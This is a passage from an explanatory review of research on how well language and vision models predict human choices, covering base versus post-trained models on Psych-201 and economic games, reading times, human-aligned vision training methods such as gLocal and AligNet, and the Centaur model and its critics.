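Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse problem, working out what someone likes from what they chose. For example, a person who takes a single black sweet over a bag of four others probably likes black sweets more than someone who takes one because there is no other option. In an earlier experiment, people ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a preference. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a model that assumes people choose rationally, and 0.97 with GPT-4o's.

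GPT-4o was thus very good at predicting how people interpret others' choices, but much worse at predicting the choices themselves. Liu and colleagues suggest this is why language models can seem human-like to people while predicting people's behaviour poorly. However, they did not ask people to predict others' choices on the same gambles, so the study cannot show whether people would have made the same errors as GPT-4o.

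More advanced models become more rational in only some tasks. Bini and Jin (2026) gave several families of language models a wide range of experiments from psychology and economics. Larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but the advanced large models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. Choices between gambles also depend on preferences, yet in Liu and colleagues' study the stronger models moved towards expected value when they reasoned. The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts. It is also easier for a model to show a typical human bias than to predict how many people will choose each of thousands of gambles.

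## Does training a language model as an assistant make it a worse predictor of people?

All five language models in the gambling study by Liu and colleagues were post-trained assistants. Training a model to give answers users prefer may make it worse at predicting people's mistakes. Two large studies from 2026 compared base models with the assistants built from them. In both studies, base models usually predicted people better, but the results seem to conflict for simple, one-off choices.

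### Psych-201

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Psych-201, a collection of 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments. Researchers contributed the data after a public call on social media. The tasks include gambles, economic games, memory tests, moral dilemmas, and judging whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" are English words.

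Each record is a transcript of one person's whole session, with the instructions, what the person saw and every response in order. To score a model, the researchers give it the transcript up to a response, calculate the negative log-likelihood of the person's actual response under the model, then add that response to the transcript and move on to the next one.

Binz and colleagues compared base models from three families (Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3) with versions trained further to follow instructions, to reason step by step or to process images. The base model predicted people better in almost every direct comparison. The best model overall was also a base model, Qwen2.5-72B, with an average loss of 1.557 nats per response. This means it typically gave a probability of about 0.21 to the response a person made. That probability is low partly because some tasks, such as free word association,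 allow thousands of answers.

### How large is the loss?

The study reports the loss as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

d = (average for post-trained model − average for base model) / standard deviation

The researchers calculated d for each experiment and averaged the results. If both models' scores follow bell curves of equal width, d also determines the chance that a randomly chosen score from the post-trained model is worse than one from the base model.

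| Type of post-training | Average d | Chance that the post-trained score is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Processing images | 0.07 | 52% |
| Following instructions | 0.11 | 53% |
| Reasoning | 0.14 | 54% |

Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small, so these effects are very small by that standard. But the standard deviation also reflects how much easier some responses are to predict than others for any model, so a model could be slightly worse on every response and still have a low d.

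The effect looks more substantial as a change in probability. Converting d into nats requires the standard deviation. If it were 0.5 nats, a d of 0.11 would lower a typical probability of 0.50 to 0.47, and if it were 1 nat, to 0.45. For comparison, Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, found that a Qwen3 base model ten times larger predicted 18 experiments from Psych-201 better by 0.118 nats, which would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.56. Instruction tuning may therefore cancel a good part of the gain from making a model ten times larger.

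### Newer models and different tasks

In the Qwen family, newer base models predicted people better than older ones, but the average d for instruction tuning also grew, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Newer assistants may still predict people no worse than older assistants did, because the base models they are compared with improved. All of these models come from one company, so the trend may reflect changes in its methods.

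The improvement in base models contrasts with the results for English reading times, which larger base models usually predict worse. Psych-201 mostly records choices and judgements rather than the time people spend on each word, so a model that has learned more rare words and facts isn't necessarily at a disadvantage.

Post-training reduced the fit in every type of experiment, but by different amounts. The average d was 0.18 in psycholinguistics, 0.12 in reasoning and 0.06 in economic games, according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*. Binz and colleagues suggest that the fit fell most in psycholinguistics because base models are models of human language. People rely on rules of thumb in reasoning tasks, and training for correct answers may overwrite what the base model had learned about those rules.

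### Describing the participant to the model

Researchers who use language models in place of volunteers often begin the prompt with a persona, such as a 35-year-old teacher from Spain. Binz and colleagues tested whether this helps predict a particular person's behaviour. Before each transcript, they added interview questions and answers giving the participant's real age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire responses, where available.

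The description made almost no difference. Its effect ranged from a d of 0.02 in favour to 0.02 against, for both base and instruction-tuned models. The effect remained negligible in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

One possible reason is that the transcript already contains the person's earlier choices. If it shows someone taking 20 risky gambles, their age adds little to a prediction of their next choice. Personas might therefore be more useful when a model has no record of the person's behaviour, and earlier studies found that they can make a model's answers resemble those of a population. But describing a group doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) asked five models to predict how specific groups had answered survey questions. All five predicted these answers less accurately than those of the whole population,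 especially for groups defined by religious practice. This was a hard test, because *SimBench* used the questions on which groups differed most.

### Bargaining, persuasion and repeated games

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions. The decisions came from four kinds of game with several rounds:

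- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to divide some money, which loses value with each round.
- In persuasion, a seller who profits from every sale tells a buyer about a product's quality, and the buyer decides whether to trust the message.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and either can leave to trade with someone else.
- In repeated matrix games, two players choose at the same time between two options, and their payoffs depend on both choices. One example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate.

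For each decision, the researchers gave each model the rules and the history of the game and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the permitted answers, such as "accept" and "reject". They rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and calculated their correlation with people's decisions. They counted the model with the higher correlation as the better predictor. They also tested matrix games that people played only once, and choices between two lotteries.

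| Setting | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In games with several rounds, base models predicted people better than their assistant-trained counterparts in 213 of 235 comparisons. The researchers excluded pairs in which either model assigned less than 80% of its probability to the permitted answers, or in which both models predicted people poorly. With every pair included, base models did better in 380 of 480 comparisons. The pairs are not fully independent, since 32 of the 120 come from the Qwen family, but base models also did better in most comparisons within each of the seven largest families.

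The effect of post-training on Google's Gemma 3 27B depended on the task. After post-training, the model's correlation with people's decisions fell from 0.42 to 0.08 in bargaining but rose from 0.46 to 0.69 for lotteries.

The format and wording of the prompt don't explain the base models' lead in the longer games. Base models won about five times as many comparisons as the post-trained models, whether both received plain text or the chat format that only the post-trained models had been trained on. In bargaining and negotiation, the researchers also tried ten wordings of the prompt, including ones that told the model to be selfish, to value fairness or to predict what a person would do. Base models won at least 92% of the comparisons with each wording.

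Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training makes models normative, meaning that they predict what people approve of, such as cooperation and fairness, even when people actually bluff or retaliate. In a one-shot game there is no earlier betrayal to punish, so people may stay closer to the strategies recommended in game theory. People's choices in the one-shot games had a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Post-trained models' predictions were also closer to the equilibrium than base models' were, with an average correlation of 0.41 for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models.

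The first round of a longer game also has no history, and in that round the post-trained models won more comparisons than the base models in bargaining (61 to 32), negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23). Only the bargaining result is statistically significant. From the second round onwards, the base models won by wide margins, such as 82 to 4 in bargaining.

This pattern could also arise simply because base models are better at continuing a sequence. After a player has rejected three offers, a base model could predict another rejection without representing anything about fairness or revenge. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the advantage comes from modelling the opponent, from using the history or from the novelty of the situations.

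The one-shot result is the weakest part of the evidence. In the paper's detailed results for these games, no model of either kind has a correlation above 0.16 with people's choices, and most of the correlations are close to zero. If the 57 wins come from these figures, then in many of them one very poor predictor narrowly beat another. The lottery result is stronger evidence, because many models there had correlations above 0.6.

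### How rewards change a model's probabilities

Many developers train assistants to earn a reward that reflects which answers human raters prefer, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. Shapira and colleagues cite a known result about the best solution to this problem:

new probability of x ∝ (base probability of x) × exp(r(x)/β)

Here r(x) is the reward for answer x, and β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the reward change the probabilities more. The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Answers with high rewards gain probability, and answers that raters dislike lose it, even if people often choose them.

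Suppose people accept a certain offer 60% of the time, and a base model predicts this rate exactly. Its average negative log-likelihood is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or 0.67 nats per choice. Now suppose r/β is higher by 2 for accepting than for rejecting. Training multiplies the odds of accepting by e², or about 7.4, which raises the predicted probability of acceptance from 0.60 to 0.92. The table shows the resulting negative log-likelihood, both for this case and for a reward that favours rejecting by the same amount.

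| Model | Predicted chance of accepting | Cost per choice | Accuracy of its top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.60 | 0.67 nats | 60% |
| Reward favours accepting | 0.92 | 1.05 nats | 60% |
| Reward favours rejecting | 0.17 | 1.14 nats | 40% |

Guessing at random gives a loss of 0.69 nats, so both rewards make the model's predictions worse than guessing. When the reward favours accepting, the model still predicts the more common response but assigns it far too high a probability. It predicts the less common response when the reward favours rejecting.

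The formula describes an idealised case in which reward training reaches its optimum. In practice, instruction tuning often also includes training the model to imitate good answers. Shapira and colleagues did not measure the rewards used to train their 120 pairs, so their results are consistent with this mechanism but do not confirm it.

### Is overconfidence the whole explanation?

If post-training only made models more confident, their top choices and accuracy would stay the same, as in the second row of the table. Binz and colleagues therefore measured how often each model's top choice matched the person's response in the experiments with a fixed set of options. Post-trained models were less accurate as well. Overconfidence may account for part of the loss, but post-training must also have changed which responses the models gave the highest probability.

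This limits what a researcher can fix by moving a model's predictions closer to an even split, because that can't change which answer is most likely. Adding randomness to the answers themselves has had mixed results. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared the correlations between questionnaires in simulated and real respondents, and more randomness moved all three tested models further from the human correlations. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), a moderate amount of randomness raised the correlation between one model's errors and people's from 0.42 to 0.51, but slightly lowered it for another model.

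After post-training, a model may still contain information it no longer expresses. Shapira and colleagues point out that if post-training had simply destroyed knowledge, post-trained models should have done worse on every task, including lotteries. *Represented but misread* (2026), which examines how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, also attributes the change to how models read out what they represent. Post-training with a different goal can improve the fit to human behaviour. Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on human choices, predicted behaviour in unfamiliar experiments better than its base model (d = 0.28).

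### Do the studies disagree about simple choices?

Shapira and colleagues found that post-training helps to predict choices between lotteries, whereas Binz and colleagues found a loss in every type of experiment. But the two studies use different scores, and a model can do better on one while doing worse on the other. Suppose people choose between a safe option and a gamble in three problems:

| Problem | People who gamble | Base model's prediction | Post-trained model's prediction |
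|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | 80% | 55% | 98% |

In this invented example, the post-trained model puts the problems in the right order, and its correlation with people's choices is 0.95, compared with 0.60 for the base model. But it is much too confident, so its average negative log-likelihood is 0.91 nats, which is worse than the base model's 0.67. The post-trained model would therefore do better than the base model on Shapira and colleagues' score but worse on Binz and colleagues'. In the gambling study, reasoning likewise raised GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with people's choices but increased its error.

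The two studies also treat disallowed answers differently. Binz and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of the exact words in the transcript, so any probability a model gives to answers the experiment doesn't allow worsens its score. Shapira and colleagues' rescaling removes that penalty. The difference probably matters less late in a session, when the transcript has made the format clear.

The data also differ in how much information the model gets about the person. Shapira and colleagues present each lottery on its own, but a gamble in Psych-201 usually comes after the same person's earlier choices. Shapira and colleagues say that base models predict better than assistant-trained models once there is a history to use. Most of Psych-201 therefore resembles the later rounds of their games, even when each choice is simple.

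The results for economic games are informative because the studies share some data. Psych-201 includes experiments from the same two publications that supplied Shapira and colleagues' repeated and one-shot matrix games. If post-training worsens predictions for one kind of game and improves them for the other, averaging the two could produce a small overall loss, such as the 0.06 in Psych-201.

The result also depends on which models are compared. The post-trained version predicted lotteries better in all eight Llama pairs, but the base version was better in 21 of the 32 Qwen pairs. A direct test would calculate both scores for the same models on the same choices, without any history.

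Hu and colleagues come close to such a test. They gave 45 models single questions from 20 datasets and asked them to predict the share of people who chose each answer. A perfect prediction scores 100, and assuming that every answer is equally popular scores 0. Among models with more than ten billion parameters, the instruction-tuned versions consistently did better than the base versions. For example, Qwen2.5-72B scored 13 as a base model and 28 after instruction tuning.

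The benefit of instruction tuning depended on how much people agreed. Across 13 pairs, it added up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer, but it lowered the score where opinion was most divided. On questions with two possible answers, tuning helped when more than about 76% of people chose the same one and hurt when fewer did. Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning added 6.5 points directly, probably because models followed the task better, and took away 1.7 points by making their predictions less spread out.

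However, Hu and colleagues asked the post-trained models to state percentages, and read the base models' predictions from next-word probabilities. They chose these methods because post-trained models did substantially better when they stated percentages. Binz and colleagues scored every model on its word probabilities, so their results may understate how well a post-trained model can predict people when asked directly.

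More capable models also predicted people better in this study. Among eight models, the score for predicting people correlated at 0.94 with performance on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but only at 0.48 with performance on competition mathematics. Extra reasoning before answering made little difference, and lowered the score of the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 41 to 39.

### Reading times

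Earlier work on reading had suggested that models trained as assistants might predict people poorly. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) tested how well surprisal from 26 models predicted reading times in the Dundee and Natural Stories corpora.

Kuribayashi and colleagues' results are mixed, although Binz and colleagues cite them as evidence that base models predict reading times better. Using surprisal alone, instruction-tuned models did better than their base models in 8 of 14 comparisons and worse in 6. The two Falcon models improved on both collections of reading times, while the GPT-3.5 models got worse on both. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that training with rewards based on human preferences might explain the difference, since Falcon's developers used supervised training instead, but the models also differed in many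 other ways.

The pattern is clearer when the comparison accounts for how well each model predicts text. Instruction tuning makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. For example, the perplexity of the smallest Llama 2 model on Dundee rose from 76 to 153. Among base models, those that predicted text less well fitted reading times better, so tuning should have improved the fit. But in 32 of 34 cases, the tuned models fitted reading times less well than the trend among base models predicted for their perplexity. These cases also include scores based on the model's uncertainty before the next word appears.

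*Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) likewise found that instruction tuning generally did not improve the fit to reading times in Natural Stories, although it did improve the fit to brain activity.

Kuribayashi and colleagues prompted tuned models to continue each sentence with simple grammar, or to predict words as imperfectly as a person would. Some of these prompts helped, but none made a tuned model predict reading times as well as the best small base models, such as the smallest GPT-2. The researchers also asked models to rank the words in a sentence by how hard they are to read. These rankings had almost no relation to people's reading times, and surprisal from the same models predicted them better. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for survey answers, where asking a post-trained model for its prediction worked better than using its word probabilities. This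 may be because people write a lot about opinions but very little about how many milliseconds they spend on a word.

### Predicting a person and acting like one

In Binz and colleagues' method, the model always predicts the next choice from the person's real history. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *mini-psych-agent*, object that this provides little evidence of how a model would behave if it took part in the experiment itself. The transcript may state that the person chose option A when the model would almost certainly have chosen B, and the model then has to predict the next choice from a situation it would rarely have reached. It also never faces the consequences of its own unusual choices, so small differences from people cannot build up over a session.

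Cao and colleagues instead had language models perform 25 psychological tasks. For each task, they trained a small network on human data to estimate how likely a person with the same history would be to make the model's choices. How human-like a model appeared on this score depended on the task and on how much of its earlier experience it could access. Giving it a memory raised the score mainly by making its choices more predictable, rather than more like people's.

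This criticism applies to simulated participants more than to prediction. A researcher who wants to forecast a person's next choice will usually have that person's real history, and Psych-201 tests prediction from such histories. Neither Psych-201 nor the games can show how much predictive ability the leading commercial assistants have lost, because the companies don't release the base versions needed for comparison.

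## Does training a model on human judgements make it perform better?

Researchers have also trained models to match people more closely and then measured how the models' performance changed. Some of these attempts improved both the match and the performance. In one study, however, two methods improved the match by almost the same amount, but one improved performance and the other badly damaged it.

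Many of these studies measure performance with few-shot learning. A researcher fits a simple classifier to the network's representations of a few labelled images, often one or five per category, and tests it on new images. Other studies measure robustness, which is how accurate the network remains on unusual or misleading images.

### Looking at the same parts of a picture

More accurate classifiers tend to rely less on the image regions that people highlight in ClickMe. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, tried to change this by giving networks a second goal during training. Their method, Harmonization, computes how strongly each pixel affects the network's output and compares this map with the human one. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, the network minimises

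loss = classification error + λ × Σᵢ ‖z(Nᵢ)⁺ − z(Hᵢ)⁺‖

Here Nᵢ and Hᵢ are the network's and people's maps at several levels of blur, and λ sets how much the match matters. The function z rescales each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign replaces negative values with 0, so only regions of above-average importance count. The maps are blurred because people's clicks are not accurate to the pixel.

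A Vision Transformer's agreement with the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the level of agreement between people, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 also improved on both measures. EfficientNetB0's agreement with the human maps rose a lot too, but its accuracy barely changed.

A network trained on human maps should match human maps, so a more informative test is whether it also resembles people in ways it wasn't trained to. Fel and colleagues showed 199 people pictures with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether each contained an animal. As more of the picture became visible, the harmonised networks' accuracy rose in a pattern closer to people's than ordinary networks' accuracy did.

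The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret. The researchers checked that ResNet-50 and VGG16 reached only their usual accuracy when trained with the same recipe but without the human maps. They describe no such check for the Vision Transformer, which benefited most. They also did not test few-shot learning or robustness.

### DreamSim and near-identical pictures

*DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir et al., 2023) trained networks on people's similarity choices instead. People saw a picture and two computer-generated variations of it, and picked the variation closer to the original. The variations differed in features such as pose, layout and colour. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) existing networks such as CLIP by adding a small set of new weights and leaving the old ones fixed.

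DreamSim's judgements matched people's on about 96% of test items, partly because the collection, NIGHTS, includes only items on which people agreed with one another.

Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?* that training on the human choices in the NIGHTS dataset made several networks better at counting objects, estimating depth, dividing a picture into regions and finding other pictures of the same object. Counting and estimating depth depend on where things are in a picture, and many NIGHTS items differ in this way.

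### The same human fit, with opposite effects

The odd-one-out choices in THINGS are between very different objects, so they mostly reflect broad categories. A network can therefore match them better by discarding finer distinctions. Suppose a network represents a beagle as (3, 1), a terrier as (3, −1) and a lorry as (−3, 0). Setting the second number to zero still separates the dogs from the lorry but makes the two breeds identical.

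Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, designed a transformation called gLocal to avoid this. As in the fitted readout described earlier, they multiply each representation by a table of weights, W. They choose W to minimise

loss = (1 − α) × L_people + α × L_neighbours + λ × ‖W − cI‖²

L_people is the negative log-likelihood of people's odd-one-out choices. L_neighbours penalises changing which ImageNet photographs are close to one another. The last term keeps W close to cI, which would only rescale the representation. α and λ set the balance between the three terms.

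The researchers compared gLocal with a "naive" transformation that, unlike gLocal, does not protect the original representation. The table shows the results for three image-text models. In anomaly detection, the model receives examples of one category and ranks new images by how poorly they fit it. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100.

| Model | Version | Odd-one-out match with people | Five-shot accuracy | Anomaly detection |
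|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 | Original | 52.8% | 53.1% | 89.7 |
| CLIP RN50 | Naive | 59.9% | 41.2% | 90.8 |
| CLIP RN50 | gLocal | 59.9% | 55.0% | 91.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Original | 46.7% | 67.7% | 90.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Naive | 60.1% | 47.6% | 92.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | gLocal | 60.1% | 69.9% | 95.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on LAION-2B | Original | 47.5% | 71.1% | 94.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on LAION-2B | Naive | 60.5% | 50.7% | 93.1 |
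| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on LAION-2B | gLocal | 60.4% | 72.3% | 96.7 |

The naive and gLocal versions have almost the same odd-one-out score. But for CLIP ViT-L/14, the naive version lost 20 points of five-shot accuracy, while gLocal gained two. The difference is in fine detail, which the odd-one-out test hardly measures. 76% of ImageNet test photographs kept the same nearest neighbour after the gLocal transformation, compared with 12% after the naive one.

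gLocal helped most in tasks that depend on broad categories. In one, the classifier learns a broad category from some of its members and has to recognise others, as if it learned "clothing" from shirts and then had to classify coats. CLIP ViT-L/14 improved from 65.3% to 71.9% on this test but only from 62.8% to 63.3% at recognising textures. Two CLIP models trained on LAION images became about a point worse at textures. Networks trained only on ImageNet gained on the broad-category tests but hardly at all elsewhere. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that these networks may not represent the concepts people use, in which case reweighting cannot bring them out.

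They also ran a control in which they replaced every human choice with a different one. The transformation then either left the representation unchanged or made performance substantially worse, so the gains depended on what people had chosen.

### AligNet

A linear transformation can only rearrange what a network already represents. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) went further and changed the networks' weights. This takes far more judgements than people can supply, so the researchers generated most of them, in three steps.

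1. They fitted a linear transformation to a large vision model, the "teacher", so that it predicted the THINGS choices. They used VICE, the statistical model of people's choices, to estimate how divided people would be on each triplet, and fitted the teacher to those probabilities rather than to single answers.
2. They sorted ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs into 500 clusters using the teacher's representations. They then drew ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's judgements.
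3. They fine-tuned other networks, the "students", to reproduce these judgements, including how uncertain the teacher was.

The teacher matched 61.7% of human choices on THINGS, against a ceiling of 66.7%. The researchers tested the students on Levels, a new set of human odd-one-out judgements they collected, which separates broad distinctions from fine ones. The table gives the range across networks.

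| Type of triplet | Before | After | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three items from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two items from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The student models could agree with the human answer more often than people agreed with each other, because the test scored the models against the most common human answer. The largest gains came on broad distinctions. For example, an ordinary Vision Transformer represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, probably because the images shared a texture, colour or background. AligNet moved lizards closer to other animals.

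The students also became uncertain about more of the triplets that people found hard. On the broad triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51.

Performance mostly improved too. With one labelled example per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, and the network DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate at recognising pet breeds. All the networks also did better on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, with gains of up to 9.5 percentage points.

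Some of this improvement could come from what the teacher, a large and capable model, had learned apart from the human judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared AligNet with a version without the human alignment, on triplets where the two disagreed, and every participant agreed more often with AligNet. This supports the claim that the human judgements improved the fit to people, but it doesn't show how much they contributed to the gain in one-shot accuracy or robustness.

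### Do the gains carry over to learning?

Demircan and colleagues tested Harmonization, DreamSim and gLocal on their two learning tasks, in which people learned a hidden rule about photographs from feedback. They compared each model with an ordinary one that had the same design and original training data.

Harmonization and gLocal raised task accuracy on average, so a simple learner using their representations found the hidden rules more easily. None of the methods consistently improved the prediction of people's choices. Some harmonised and gLocal models predicted them better, but others did not. DreamSim made the predictions worse.

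This is surprising, because task accuracy had the strongest correlation with human fit (0.73) across the models in that study. If higher accuracy by itself made a representation more human-like, these two methods should also have improved the fit. They evidently helped the learner on trials where people still made mistakes, or changed its mistakes in ways that did not match people's.

gLocal's gain in accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks. The 49 features behind the hidden rules came from people's odd-one-out choices on THINGS, and gLocal had been trained on choices from the same database. It could therefore have learned to emphasise the very properties that the rules depend on. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to tell how well gLocal would work elsewhere. Its failure to improve the fit consistently is more telling, since it had this head start.

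Harmonization had no such advantage. Its representations even became less similar to the 49 features, yet the learner's accuracy still rose on average.

The methods gave uneven results on similarity judgements too. DreamSim improved performance on NIGHTS, the collection it was trained on, but gave mixed results on the ratings collected by Peterson and his co-authors. gLocal's results on those ratings were also mixed here, although its developers had reported a large improvement, in which the correlation for CLIP ViT-L/14 rose from 0.26 to 0.69. The difference may be because Demircan and colleagues had only the ratings for animals, fruits and vegetables. A better arrangement of broad categories does little to help a model compare one fruit with another.

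### Good learners that are unlike people

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, found that a network can learn well from a few examples without human-like representations. They compared 491 vision models and found a U-shaped relation. The models most like people and those least like people both learned well, and those in between did worse.

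They had predicted this shape from information theory. A simplified version of the argument starts with questions such as "Is this picture more like A or B?" Suppose a model gives the human answer with probability p, and people choose A and B equally often. The model's answer then provides this many bits of information about the human one:

I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A model that agrees with people 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits of information, one that agrees 70% of the time provides 0.12, and one that agrees half the time provides none. But a model that agrees 10% of the time also provides 0.53 bits, because anyone who knows it usually disagrees with people can reverse its answers. A learner can detect this pattern from human-labelled examples, so systematic disagreement can be as useful as agreement.

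It is less clear whether this explains the low end of the curve for real networks. In the odd-one-out comparison of nearly 80 networks, even poorly matched ones such as ViT-S/32 agreed with people more often than chance, so they were far from systematically disagreeing. A network might instead learn well because it represents something useful that people's similarity judgements leave out.

The most human-like models also coped better with misleading photographs and with changes in the type of image. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that resembling people is often sufficient for learning well from limited data, but not necessary. However, their models had not been trained to resemble people, so the study can't show how such training would affect a particular model.

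### Teaching multimodal models to give human reasons

E and colleagues applied the idea to multimodal models that answer in words. They started with 66 numbers describing each THINGS object, one for each property, such as "food-related" or "metallic". To find which property mattered most to each human choice, they removed one property at a time and recalculated the probability of the choice. A language model then wrote an explanation based on the property that mattered most, and they trained the multimodal models to produce the explanation followed by the human answer.

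The training set had 80,000 of these triplets. It also had about 229,000 ordinary examples, such as captions and questions about images, to keep the models from losing other skills. The table shows the results for three sizes of Qwen3-VL. MMMU tests knowledge and reasoning in many academic subjects, and MMBench tests a broad range of visual skills.

| Size | Odd-one-out match, before → after | MMMU, before → after | MMBench, before → after |
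|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 53.4% → 56.8% | 48.4% → 51.6% | 83.0% → 81.4% |
| 8 billion | 52.3% → 57.0% | 50.7% → 54.2% | 83.9% → 83.9% |
| 30 billion | 55.4% → 56.2% | 53.2% → 57.6% | 87.4% → 83.9% |

The researchers describe the lower MMBench scores as a slight "alignment tax", but all three models gained more on MMMU than they lost on MMBench. The losses were uneven. The smallest model's score for spatial relationships fell from 67% to 49%, while its score for reasoning about physical properties rose from 67% to 75%, possibly because the 66 properties describe what objects are like and not where they are.

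The gains and losses may not come from the human judgements. The benchmark results compare the trained models with the originals, and the trained models had also been trained on the 229,000 ordinary examples.

The explanations do seem to have improved the match with people. A related model, Qwen2.5-VL, matched 56.6% of human choices before training, 56.2% after training on the choices alone, and 59.3% after training on choices and explanations together. This improvement is odd, because another model judged only 70% of the explanations logically valid.

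### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues trained a language model called Centaur on human behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains transcripts of more than 60,000 people making over ten million choices in 160 experiments. As with DreamSim, the researchers kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of added ones. The training rewarded the model only for predicting people's responses, not for predicting the rest of the transcript, including the instructions.

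Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than Llama did. In nearly every experiment, it also beat the specialised models psychologists had built for that task. It still matched Llama on a short test made up of standard benchmarks, so learning to predict human mistakes did not noticeably make it worse at answering questions correctly.

Predicting new people in familiar experiments is easier than predicting behaviour in new ones. The tests on Psych-201 are therefore more informative, because Binz and colleagues could use experiments that Centaur was not trained on. Centaur's average advantage over its base model was a Cohen's d of 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. By the same conversion as for post-training, a randomly chosen score from Centaur would be better than one from its base model about 58% of the time. The 95% range is wide, from roughly 0.08 to 0.48, but the average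 is more than twice the loss from instruction tuning (0.11).

The benefit does not extend to every task. E and colleagues found that Centaur matched 52.0% of human odd-one-out choices, slightly fewer than each of three Qwen3-VL models that had not been trained on human judgements, when those models reasoned before answering. However, the Qwen models could see the pictures, while Centaur works only with text.

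### Does Centaur understand the task?

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that Centaur fits patterns in people's responses without understanding the task. They replaced the instructions with an instruction to always choose the same option. A model that followed it should have predicted that option, but Centaur kept predicting the answers people had given in the original experiment.

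This result may not reveal a fault in Centaur, because the people in the transcripts never received the altered instructions and their recorded answers plainly do not follow them. If a transcript shows someone ignoring an instruction 20 times in a row, it is reasonable to predict that they will ignore it again. The result does show that Centaur can predict well while giving the instructions little weight. To find out whether that is a mistake, researchers would have to give the altered instructions to people as well.

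Centaur's success in new experiments also counts against the simplest version of the criticism, that it memorised the answers to particular tasks. It could still have learned general human habits, such as repeating a choice that was just rewarded, which would help it in many experiments even if it didn't understand the instructions.

*Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur on tasks further from its training data. Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while people typically recall about seven, and it produced reaction times of one millisecond. A person would fail to recall 256 digits without being trained to fail. Centaur's defenders could argue that it didn't learn this limit because no experiment in Psych-101, its training data, asks people to remember hundreds of digits. But a researcher who wants to use Centaur to try out a new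 experiment can't know in advance whether it falls within the range where the model behaves like a person.

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) accept that Centaur predicts people's next choices well, but they found that its behaviour differs systematically from people's when it completes an experiment itself. Cao and colleagues warned about this gap. Binz, Akata and colleagues had reported human-like results from such simulations in a few tasks, including one in which people choose between exploring an unfamiliar option and sticking with a good one. The two findings are compatible if the quality of the simulations varies between tasks.

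## Does a good fit show that a model represents things as people do?

Centaur predicts many human choices well, but it may do so in a way that has little in common with how people decide. The same doubt applies to any model with a readout fitted to human data. Fitting can make very different representations predict the same responses, so a good score may not show which representation is closest to people's.

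### Two networks with the same fitted score

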